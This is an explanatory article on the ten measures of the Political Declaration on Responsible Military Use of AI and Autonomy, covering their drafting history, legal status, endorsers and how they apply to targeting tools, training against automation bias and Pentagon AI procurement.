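# The Ten Measures of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

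## What the Declaration is and how twelve practices became ten measures

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page, non-binding statement about how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States published a first draft on 16 February 2023, at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and issued a revised text that November after negotiating it with other governments. The Declaration has a preamble on general aims, ten measures lettered A to J, six pledges about carrying them out, and a paragraph of definitions. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it.

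### Legal standing

A political declaration is a public statement of intent by governments. No parliament ratifies it and no court can enforce it. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, put the point flatly: the Declaration neither alters the existing legal obligations of the endorsing states nor adds new ones. Their reading carries some weight, since Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the text. (Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, did not.)

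Some of the Declaration restates duties that states already have, so not all of it is optional. *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI*, a commentary on the Duke University blog Lawfire, appeared within days of the February draft and quotes a warning from Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict. Schmitt agreed with the content but worried that states would take a "political norm" to be non-binding by definition. He pointed out that states already have a legal duty to review new weapons, and that a commander who brings a destructive AI system into battle must by law have an adequate understanding of how it is likely to behave there. He wanted a caveat to that effect. The November text has none, although its preamble uses "must" for compliance with international law, while the ten measures use "should".

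The main law at issue is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict. It governs how parties fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they expect, and must take precautions to spare civilians. Steene and Jenks note that these fundamental principles bind every state as customary law, while treaties bind only the states that join them. This is why the preamble refers to "applicable international law". The United States, for instance, is not a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which most other states have joined. Two governments that endorse the same sentence of the Declaration can therefore have different legal duties under it.

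### Definitions and scope

The Declaration defines AI broadly, as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence". Its examples are recognising patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions and generating recommendations. An AI application may steer a physical machine or be entirely digital. The definition sets no technical threshold, so an old rule-based program for sorting radar returns could arguably qualify along with a large neural network.

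One of those examples, "generating recommendations", is new. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, quotes the February definition, whose list ended with "taking action" instead. The change gives more prominence to advisory software. It probably does not narrow the scope, because the November text adds that AI could "guide or change the behavior of an autonomous physical system".

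The endorsing states describe autonomy even more loosely, as a spectrum and as involving a system that operates without further human intervention after activation. A drone that holds its altitude while a pilot steers would be near one end, and an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets by itself once activated, would be near the other. The Declaration sets no point on the spectrum where special rules begin.

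This vagueness helped the Declaration's drafters avoid a dispute over definitions. A UN group of governmental experts has been trying for years to characterise lethal autonomous weapon systems, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that the group still had no agreed wording at the end of 2024. The drafters acknowledged "a range of interpretations" and offered definitions only for the purpose of their own text. They did not define "responsible", the most important adjective in the title. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) identifies this as a main criticism of both the Declaration and the call to action that governments adopted at the Hague summit, since neither explains what "responsible AI" entails.

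The measures apply to "military AI capabilities", a term that covers much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks insist that it is not a euphemism for weapons. These capabilities include decision-support systems (software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes), tools that collect and fuse intelligence and surveillance data, and programs for finance, payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. Until then, diplomacy on military AI had dealt mostly with lethal autonomous weapons, so the Declaration covered subjects that the UN experts did not. But measures that must apply to both a missile and a payroll system can't be very specific about either, which partly explains why they so often use words like "appropriate" and "relevant".

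### The ten measures

The table paraphrases each measure and gives the number of the corresponding practice in the February draft.

| Measure | Subject | What states should do | February no. |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adopting principles | Ensure that their military organisations adopt and implement these principles for responsible AI | 4 |
| B | Lawful use | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of AI consistent with international law; consider how AI could help protect civilians | 1 |
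| C | Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence AI, including weapons | 3 |
| D | Bias | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | 6 |
| E | Care | Ensure that relevant personnel exercise appropriate care in development, deployment and use | 5 |
| F | Auditability | Develop AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can see into and audit | 7 |
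| G | Training | Train those who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny | 8 |
| H | Defined uses | Give each capability explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it to fulfil them | 9 |
| I | Testing | Test rigorously across the whole life cycle; check that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features | 10 |
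| J | Safeguards | Guard against failures, for example with the means to detect unintended consequences and to switch a system off | 11 |

### Where the wording came from

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, observes that the February 2023 draft essentially restated existing US policy. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO followed in October 2021 with principles that the American Society of International Law's note calls substantially similar. In January 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit, the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

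Steene and Jenks trace measure D (bias) to the Pentagon's "equitable" principle, which commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and compare it with NATO's version. The February draft used the Pentagon's phrase "deliberate steps", but the November text uses NATO's "proactive steps". For measure C (senior oversight), they cite as an example Directive 3000.09, under which senior officials review most autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding. The remaining Pentagon principles correspond about as closely to other measures: "responsible" to E (care), "traceable" to F (auditability), "reliable" to H and I (defined uses and testing), and "governable" to J (safeguards).

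The State Department departed from Pentagon usage in one respect by using "international humanitarian law" (IHL) in the Declaration instead of "law of war", the term used in Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's legal manual. The Lawfire commentary found the choice curious, because the manual notes that some people understand IHL more narrowly, as excluding the law of neutrality. But the term most foreign governments use was surely the practical choice for a text that needed foreign signatures.

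### From the February draft to the November text

Reactions to the draft were divided. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it a building block for international coordination, in posts reported by DefenseScoop, a US defence-technology news site. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the treaty effort. The Lawfire commentary, by contrast, welcomed the draft as a starting point but urged Washington not to accept limits that the law does not require and that an AI-equipped enemy would ignore.

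At the end of October 2023, more than eight months after the draft's release, the American Society of International Law's note reported that no endorsing state had been announced. Two days later, on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Negotiators had worked on the text in the interval, and Depp says they mostly haggled over individual words. The "best practices" of February became "measures", and only measure H (defined uses) kept its February wording exactly. The negotiators reduced the list from twelve to ten by deleting one practice and moving another.

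The deleted practice, second on the February list, called for states to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and jointly with Britain and France. According to Depp, the practice was deleted because many prospective signatories thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. Palayer and Bruun give the same reason but cite Depp for it, so theirs is not independent evidence. Steene and Jenks do not discuss the deletion. Depp's explanation is plausible because Austria, Ireland and Malta, which all belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, endorsed the November text.

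Deleting the commitment to human control over nuclear weapons made little difference at the launch, because the only nuclear-armed states on the list, the United States, Britain and France, had already given that commitment elsewhere. The deletion also removed a drafting problem. The Lawfire commentary had pointed out that, under a standard rule of legal interpretation, a demand for human control over nuclear weapons alone could be read as implying that no other weapon needs it. The deletion mattered more once Israel joined, since Depp lists Israel among the nuclear-armed states that had made no statement about human control of their arsenals. Depp thinks a nuclear commitment is still sorely needed and would pursue it among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

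The twelfth practice, on continued discussion, was the second to leave the list. The commitment moved to the closing pledges, where the endorsing states undertake to continue discussions among themselves, to refine the measures or add new ones, and to engage the rest of the international community. If anything, it is firmer there, because the pledges use "will" instead of the February practice's "should". Depp, who calls the commitment largely unnecessary, is mistaken in writing that the new text "completely abandoned" it.

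The November text did drop the practice's last sentence, which said the discussions were to cover how states would apply the practices to their exports of military AI. It does not mention exports at all. Its measures concern the "development, deployment, or use" of AI capabilities, and none of those words clearly covers selling a targeting aid to another country's army. Neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks mention this omission, though it may matter more than the nuclear omission for states that buy their military AI abroad.

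### Who has endorsed it

The Declaration was formally launched on 13 November 2023. The U.S. State Department's announcement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), names 45 states besides the United States, for a total of 46. About thirty are European. The others include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco, but no Latin American country.

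The number of endorsing states then rose slowly. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, gave 47 later that November, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gave 54 for the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024. Palayer and Bruun, citing the State Department's page, put the total at 58 at the end of December 2024, in the last weeks of the administration that had sponsored the text. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, were describing the United States as stepping back from leadership in this field.

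China has never been on the list, although some secondary accounts count it among the endorsers. It is not one of the 46 names, and the South China Morning Post noted its absence at the time. The error probably comes from the Hague summit's call to action, a separate and vaguer document that China joined in the same week that the United States published its draft. Russia, India, Pakistan, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were also missing at the launch, as were two NATO members, Norway and Poland.

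Israel was also absent then, and older lists of absentees include it, but it has since endorsed the Declaration. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024) listed it among the newer endorsers that October, with Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia and New Zealand. Israel confirmed its endorsement in a submission to the UN Secretary-General the following year.

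## Lawful use, senior oversight, care and training (measures B, C, E and G)

Four of the ten measures mainly concern the lawyers who examine a military AI system, the senior officials who approve it, the staff who build and run it, and the commanders who act on its output. Negotiators reworded all four between February and November 2023, removing the draft's general reference to human judgment.

### Measure B: lawful use

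Under measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that they use military AI consistently with their obligations under international law. The measure applies to the state as a whole and does not specify the stage at which it must take these steps. Steene and Jenks give training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations as further examples.

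Legal review has the longest history of these steps. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no procedure and does not require states to publish the result. It binds the roughly 170 states that have joined the protocol, but not the United States, Israel or Singapore, which have endorsed the Declaration without joining the protocol. In warning about the February draft, Schmitt treated weapons review as a duty of states generally. The United States nonetheless reviews its weapons, under a Pentagon policy slightly older than the protocol.

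Weapons reviews work better for a shell or a rifle than for software that changes every few weeks. In *Winning by the Rules*, an article on improving these reviews, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can. Neither Article 36 nor measure B has a rule on when an updated model counts as a new weapon.

Measure B applies to every military AI capability, whether or not it is a weapon. Suppose a tool uses drone video, intercepted calls and records of earlier strikes to score every building in a district as a possible target, then lists the highest scores first on an analyst's screen. An officer picks from the list and an aircraft drops a bomb. Lawyers reviewed the bomb and the aircraft years ago and found both lawful. But the tool doesn't fire anything, and if a procurement office bought it as intelligence software, the weapons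 lawyers may never have seen it. If it regularly scores schools as command posts, the officer will end up attacking civilians even though the bomb and the aircraft are lawful. One can argue that the tool is a "means or method of warfare" and so falls under Article 36, but Measure B covers it whether or not that argument succeeds.

Similar tools are already in use. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used for targeting with about twenty people. A comparable cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed more than two thousand. US Central Command reportedly used the system extensively in the war against Iran. American lawmakers have also noticed the gap. A House plan, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, would require the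 Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further and treat the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

The February version of measure B was stricter. It called for "effective" steps to ensure that states would "only" use AI lawfully. Effectiveness can be checked against results, so if unlawful strikes kept happening, the steps would have failed. The current word, "appropriate", leaves each state to judge its own effort. The loss of "only" matters less, since using a system consistently with the law already excludes using it unlawfully.

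The negotiators added that states "should also consider" how AI could help them implement IHL and better protect civilians. Steene and Jenks read this as going beyond what the law requires. For instance, the same ranking tool could flag hospitals and shelters before a strike. But because states need only consider such uses, a government that does so and then takes no action has still complied.

Measure B therefore mixes law with policy, and early readers of the draft disagreed about what confusion this would cause. Schmitt feared that states would mistake binding duties for optional ones. In *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI*, the retired US Air Force general Charles Dunlap feared that optional norms would come to restrict forces more than the law does. He cites two Army lawyers, Charles Pede and Peter Hayden, who argued in 2021 that twenty years of counterinsurgency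 had accustomed commanders and the public to rules of engagement much tighter than the law of war. Dunlap thinks these habits could contribute to "catastrophic defeat" in a large war.

The two warnings are compatible, and a note on each measure's legal status would have addressed both. Dunlap wanted Washington to be clear about that status. For measure B, the note might have described reviewing a new weapon as a legal duty, at least for parties to the protocol, and reviewing a payroll program as policy, along with everything in the measure's second sentence. Dunlap's worry seems weaker here than for the other measures, because the first sentence of B requires no result beyond what the law already requires.

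Governments disagree about the law itself. Dunlap points out that most hold that a state may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack", while the United States claims the right to do so against any illegal use of force. Measure B refers to states' "respective obligations", so each government applies its own reading of the law.

### Measure C: senior oversight

Under measure C, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI with high-consequence applications. The February draft lacked the two adverbs but covered "all" such capabilities, "including, but not limited to, weapon systems". The negotiators deleted "all" and changed "weapon systems" to "such weapon systems". The draft seemed to count every weapon system as high-consequence, but in the November text only those with high-consequence applications clearly count.

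The Declaration does not define "high-consequence" or "senior". The ranking tool is high-consequence on any sensible reading. A program that assigns surgeons to field hospitals or predicts when helicopter parts will fail might be too. Each state decides which systems count, and whether the overseer is a minister, a general or the head of a procurement office.

Measure C also does not cover use. Steene and Jenks confirm that this is deliberate and point to measures B, E and G for that stage. But some of the most important decisions about a targeting system come after deployment. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, software the Israeli army used to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender probably reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If so, the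 decisive choice was how high the system's confidence level had to be before a person became a target. A commander can change that threshold long after senior officials have approved the software, and measure C would not require those officials to review it again.

Directive 3000.09, Steene and Jenks's example of measure C in practice, is far more specific than the measure itself. It requires two senior reviews of autonomous weapons. Before formal development begins, three officials must approve the project: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Working from a design and a plan, they consider whether commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, whether the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, how its developers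 will test it, and what a preliminary legal review has found.

Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place. At this stage, the officials need test results, a completed legal review, training and operating procedures, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. A working group that includes the Pentagon's general counsel and its testing office advises them.

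Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected;
- defensive systems that operators supervise and that intercept sudden or massed attacks on crewed bases, ships and vehicles, by hitting objects such as missiles and not people;
- similar supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

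The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover laboratory research or early experiments, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for it, told reporters in remarks that Breaking Defense published. He added that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The first exemption is the widest. A missile that homes in on a tank an operator has picked is plainly semi-autonomous. A drone that searches a valley for any vehicle in a column the operator has "selected" is harder to classify, and the classification determines whether it gets a senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap. The ranking tool gets no review under the directive because it is not a weapon. So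 the American example implements only part of measure C.

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* appeared in October 2023, days before the Declaration's relaunch. Congress has since required a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as well as notice of any waiver.

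### Whether Directive 3000.09 has changed

The Pentagon did not replace the directive in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject still treated the January 2023 version as current in March 2026. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending when Tan wrote on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. No revised text appears to be public, although the secretary must tell the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

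The likely direction is clearer. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Pentagon that June, Gallego (2026) asked, among other things, whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June. Liang's (2026) *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes them as stressing human judgment and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law, but does not specify what human judgment would involve.

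None of this bears directly on whether the United States is keeping to the Declaration. Measure C prescribes no procedure, so the United States could shorten or merge the two reviews and still say that senior officials oversee its weapons "appropriately".

### Measure E: care

Under Measure E, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI. The February draft specified that this care included "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the negotiators deleted that phrase without replacing it.

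The phrase came from Directive 3000.09. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A commander who decides when, where and why to launch an autonomous weapon has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody has hands-on control of the weapon or approves the individual targets.

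Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletion. One plausible reason is that the phrase was American vocabulary and other governments had their own. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, and Britain's refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase also doesn't suit software such as a payroll program. With both this phrase and the commitment on nuclear weapons deleted, none of the ten measures now states that a human must make any particular decision. The preamble still mentions "a responsible human chain of command and control", and measure G still mentions judgment, but as something training should make possible.

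Steene and Jenks write that "appropriate care" in armed conflict would "of course" include obeying the law of war. For development and purchasing, they cite a 2022 Pentagon strategy that describes care as considering risks from the outset of a project and reducing them, "while enabling AI development at the pace the Department needs", so the American idea of care includes speed. Steene and Jenks explain that the word "relevant" recognises that different people build, deploy and use a system.

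The legal half of this reading adds little, since soldiers must obey the law anyway. Directive 3000.09 suggests a fuller reading. It requires those who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care, according to the Pentagon's official account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive lists the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement as additional requirements, so care should mean more than compliance. For the ranking tool, care might mean that an engineer tests it on data from the district where the army will use it, and that an analyst looks at the evidence behind a high score before passing the score on. The Declaration leaves all of this to the endorsing states.

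### Measure G: training

Measure G covers the people who use military AI or approve its use, which in practice means operators and commanders. States should train them to understand a system's capabilities and limitations "sufficiently" to make appropriate, context-informed judgments. The law arguably requires part of this already, since Schmitt points out that a commander must understand how a destructive AI system is likely to behave. The measure sets no test for "sufficiently", and what trainees can learn depends on the documentation and test results that developers give them.

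The February draft had nearly the same content but lacked the last element, "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Automation bias is over-trust in a machine. It leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, such as striking a school because it tops the list. It also leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an officer might overlook the hospital next door because the tool did not flag it.

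Steene and Jenks explain that the words were added because people who "reflexively or thoughtlessly" agree with a system are not exercising judgment. A May 2025 draft from the UN experts on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias.

Steene and Jenks then make the empirical claim that understanding a system "will also mitigate" the risk. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues is the most direct test so far with a military population. Of the three researchers, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have been involved in or supportive of US policy in this area, and Laura Resnick Samotin works at the US Military Academy at West Point, where they ran the experiment. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, choosing those aged 25 or under who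 had attended university.

Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct and whether participants heard that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing.

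For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it.

| Outcome | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

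The predicted chances are higher because they cover only the rounds where the AI was wrong. Either way, cadets made this error less than half as often.

The figures on correct advice deserve less confidence. Kahn and colleagues interpret them as algorithm aversion, the unwarranted rejection of a machine's advice, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. But 1,592 is about the total number of easier rounds in which the public received AI advice, so it appears to include rounds where participants had already given the answer the AI recommended. Those participants would count as rejecting advice they agreed with. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

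The cadets' advantage does not by itself show that understanding reduces over-trust. They scored higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25), but in the statistical model, being a cadet predicted whether someone followed wrong advice, while the index did not. Something else about the cadets, such as military training, selection or motivation, may explain the gap. They were also better at the task. During practice they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, which is close to chance, and a person who is guessing has some reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The index also measures general acquaintance with AI, while measure G concerns knowledge of the particular system in use.

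Another result supports measure G better. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). So the cadets adjusted their trust to what they knew about the adviser's limits, which is what measure G is meant to achieve.

Training could also fall short in ways the experiment did not examine, since the experiment could not detect errors of omission and involved students at screens, not officers in combat. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones, so a better ranking tool may need more vigilant users. A short familiarisation course might do harm, because an earlier analysis of the nine-country survey found that over-trust was concentrated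 among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most.

Measure G does not mention the opposite error, in which operators override a system that is correct. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it. They also describe the danger of standing procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a procedure may understand the system well. The fault would lie with the commanders who wrote the procedure, and measure C does not oblige senior officials to review it because it is a decision about use.

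## Bias, records, defined uses, testing and shutdown (measures D, F, H, I and J)

Measures D, F, H, I and J concern the system itself, and they are easiest to follow in the order they arise in a project. Someone decides what the system is for (H), engineers choose its data (D) and document their work (F), testers try it out (I), and someone plans for malfunctions (J). Much of the measures' wording predates even the Pentagon's 2020 principles. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, which a panel of advisers wrote for the Pentagon in 2019, already included an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", "transparent and auditable" methods, and a way to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave.

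### Measure H: defined uses

Under measure H, military AI capabilities should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and states should ensure that engineers design them for those uses. The stated use comes first because engineers and testers judge everything else against it. For example, the stated use of the tool that scores a district's buildings as possible targets might be to find buildings from which an armed group is operating, for an analyst to check. Engineers then know what data they need, and testers know that a school at the top of the list is an error. If the stated use were instead "to support targeting", nobody could say for certain what an error is. Steene and Jenks add that the vaguer the use, the more likely a system is to do things nobody intended.

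This works well for a missile seeker or a program that predicts engine failures. It is harder to apply to a large language model, which the same staff might use to summarise intelligence reports, write code or propose targets.

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, is now buying such models in bulk. In May 2026 it announced agreements to put eight companies' products on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions three areas (warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations) that cover nearly everything a defence ministry does. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies were still finalising their contracts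 on the day of the announcement. In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that it had given no details of the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use.

"Lawful operational use" is not a defined use under measure H. It rules out illegal uses, but testers could not use it to set a pass mark.

One answer is that the agreements only supply a component. Similarly, an army defines uses for the programs that run on a database engine, not for the engine itself. On this view, a tool that condenses intercepted messages into a morning summary is one capability and a target-ranking tool built on the same model is another, each with its own stated use and tests. American policy leans this way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, requires that the AI technologies agencies choose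 be "optimized for their intended use". Even Warren, a critic of the agreements, asked how the Pentagon picks a model for "a particular use case" and compares the accuracy of rival models for that use.

But measure H also calls for engineers to design the capability for its intended functions. The companies built their general-purpose models before the Pentagon had decided how to use them, so Pentagon engineers can only adapt them. Staff with a chat window decide the use as they type. The War Department reports that on GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, 1.3 million people deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) within five months. If each agent counts as a separate application, no office could write and check that many definitions. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) describes a similar lack of definition at the REAIM summit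 in A Coruña, where people repeatedly mentioned "AI solutions" without specifying the solution or the problem.

The component view seems right for tools that a team builds for a purpose, which should include anything used for targeting. It doesn't work for open-ended chat access, where a ministry can only forbid certain uses and train its staff. Anthropic, which is not among the eight companies, had contract terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. According to Warren, the Pentagon was still litigating in July to remove them. Such exclusions narrow what a model may do, but they don't define a use any more than "lawful" does.

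### Measure D: bias

Under Measure D, the shortest of the ten, states should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". Bias here means a systematic lean in a system's outputs, and armies build in some biases on purpose. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that helps screen officers for promotion. A service short of air defence officers or linguists may want the software to favour them. The same software might also mark women down because earlier boards promoted few of them, which nobody intended the software to do. The word "unintended" limits the measure to the second kind of bias. The measure uses "minimize" rather than "eliminate" because, in Steene and Jenks's view, no one could meet the stricter standard.

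Depp takes the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps as a sign that states should fix bias before it appears. That is a reasonable reading, although the measure lists no steps that would count as proactive. The word "unintended" also narrows the measure in a way that Steene and Jenks do not discuss. If a government deliberately set its software to treat every young man of one ethnic group as a suspect, the bias would be intended, so measure D would not cover it and measure B (lawful use) would have to.

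Most of the unintended biases that Steene and Jenks list concern personal characteristics such as race, religion, sex and national origin. Target recognition also has less familiar ones. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which software helps a submarine crew classify ships seen through the periscope. A fishing boat appears with a harpoon on board, and the software can't clearly classify it as "military" or "civilian". A heat map, which highlights the parts of the picture that influenced each score, shows that the harpoon raised the military score. The display warns the crew that a person needs to check the classification, and that person can then discount the harpoon.

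The scenario is an illustration by engineers at the sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, not a measurement of a fielded system. The software in it indicates that its classification is uncertain. A more confident classifier would give the crew less reason to look at the heat map. The error would also affect a particular group, fishing communities that use harpoons.

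Average accuracy can hide a bias like this. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 ships in a test set are harpoon boats. A classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still score 98%. Testers would find the fault only if they had thought to count harpoon boats separately.

### Measure F: records

Under Measure F, the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that engineers use to develop a capability should be "transparent to and auditable by" the state's "relevant defense personnel". The February draft required only that they be auditable, without specifying by whom. The measure should allow these personnel to look at the training pictures, which may be necessary to learn why a system treats a harpoon as evidence of a warship.

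Depp calls the new wording a "sturdier commitment" because it adds transparency to auditability. Steene and Jenks stress that the measure does not require that anyone outside the defence establishment be able to understand or audit the material.

Both readings hold, because the measure has become stronger inside a ministry and weaker for everyone else. Requiring transparency helps the ministry's auditors, who could in principle audit a million lines of undocumented code but would hardly find it transparent. Under the February draft, a parliamentary committee or a court could at least have argued that "auditable" included an audit on its behalf. The November text confines the commitment to defence personnel, and the word "relevant" lets the ministry choose which of them. Depp's gain is also partly a return to older language, because the Defense Innovation Board's text had "transparent and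 auditable" and the February draft had dropped "transparent".

Commercial models make even internal transparency difficult, because the company holds the training data and knows the methods, and may regard both as trade secrets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the new suppliers include open-source ones, Breaking Defense reported. Open models help only partly, because they may be published without their training data. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require a standard "model card" before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would report the assessments performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. That would serve both measures F and H, though an auditor would want more than a representative sample of the data.

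Measure F, too, covers only development. After a wrong strike, investigators would want to know what the ranking tool recommended that day, from which inputs, and what the analyst did with the recommendation. Records of how engineers built the tool would not contain this information. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would fill this gap for the United States. Liang reports that it would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic.

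### Measure I: testing

Under Measure I, states should subject a capability's safety, security and effectiveness to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within its defined uses and across its whole life cycle. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is good enough for its stated use, and the endorsing states later set up a working group on it. Steene and Jenks take "appropriate and rigorous" to mean that the worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the testing should be. On this reading, the ranking tool needs more rigorous testing than a payroll program, because its mistakes may kill people, while a clerk can reclaim money paid in error.

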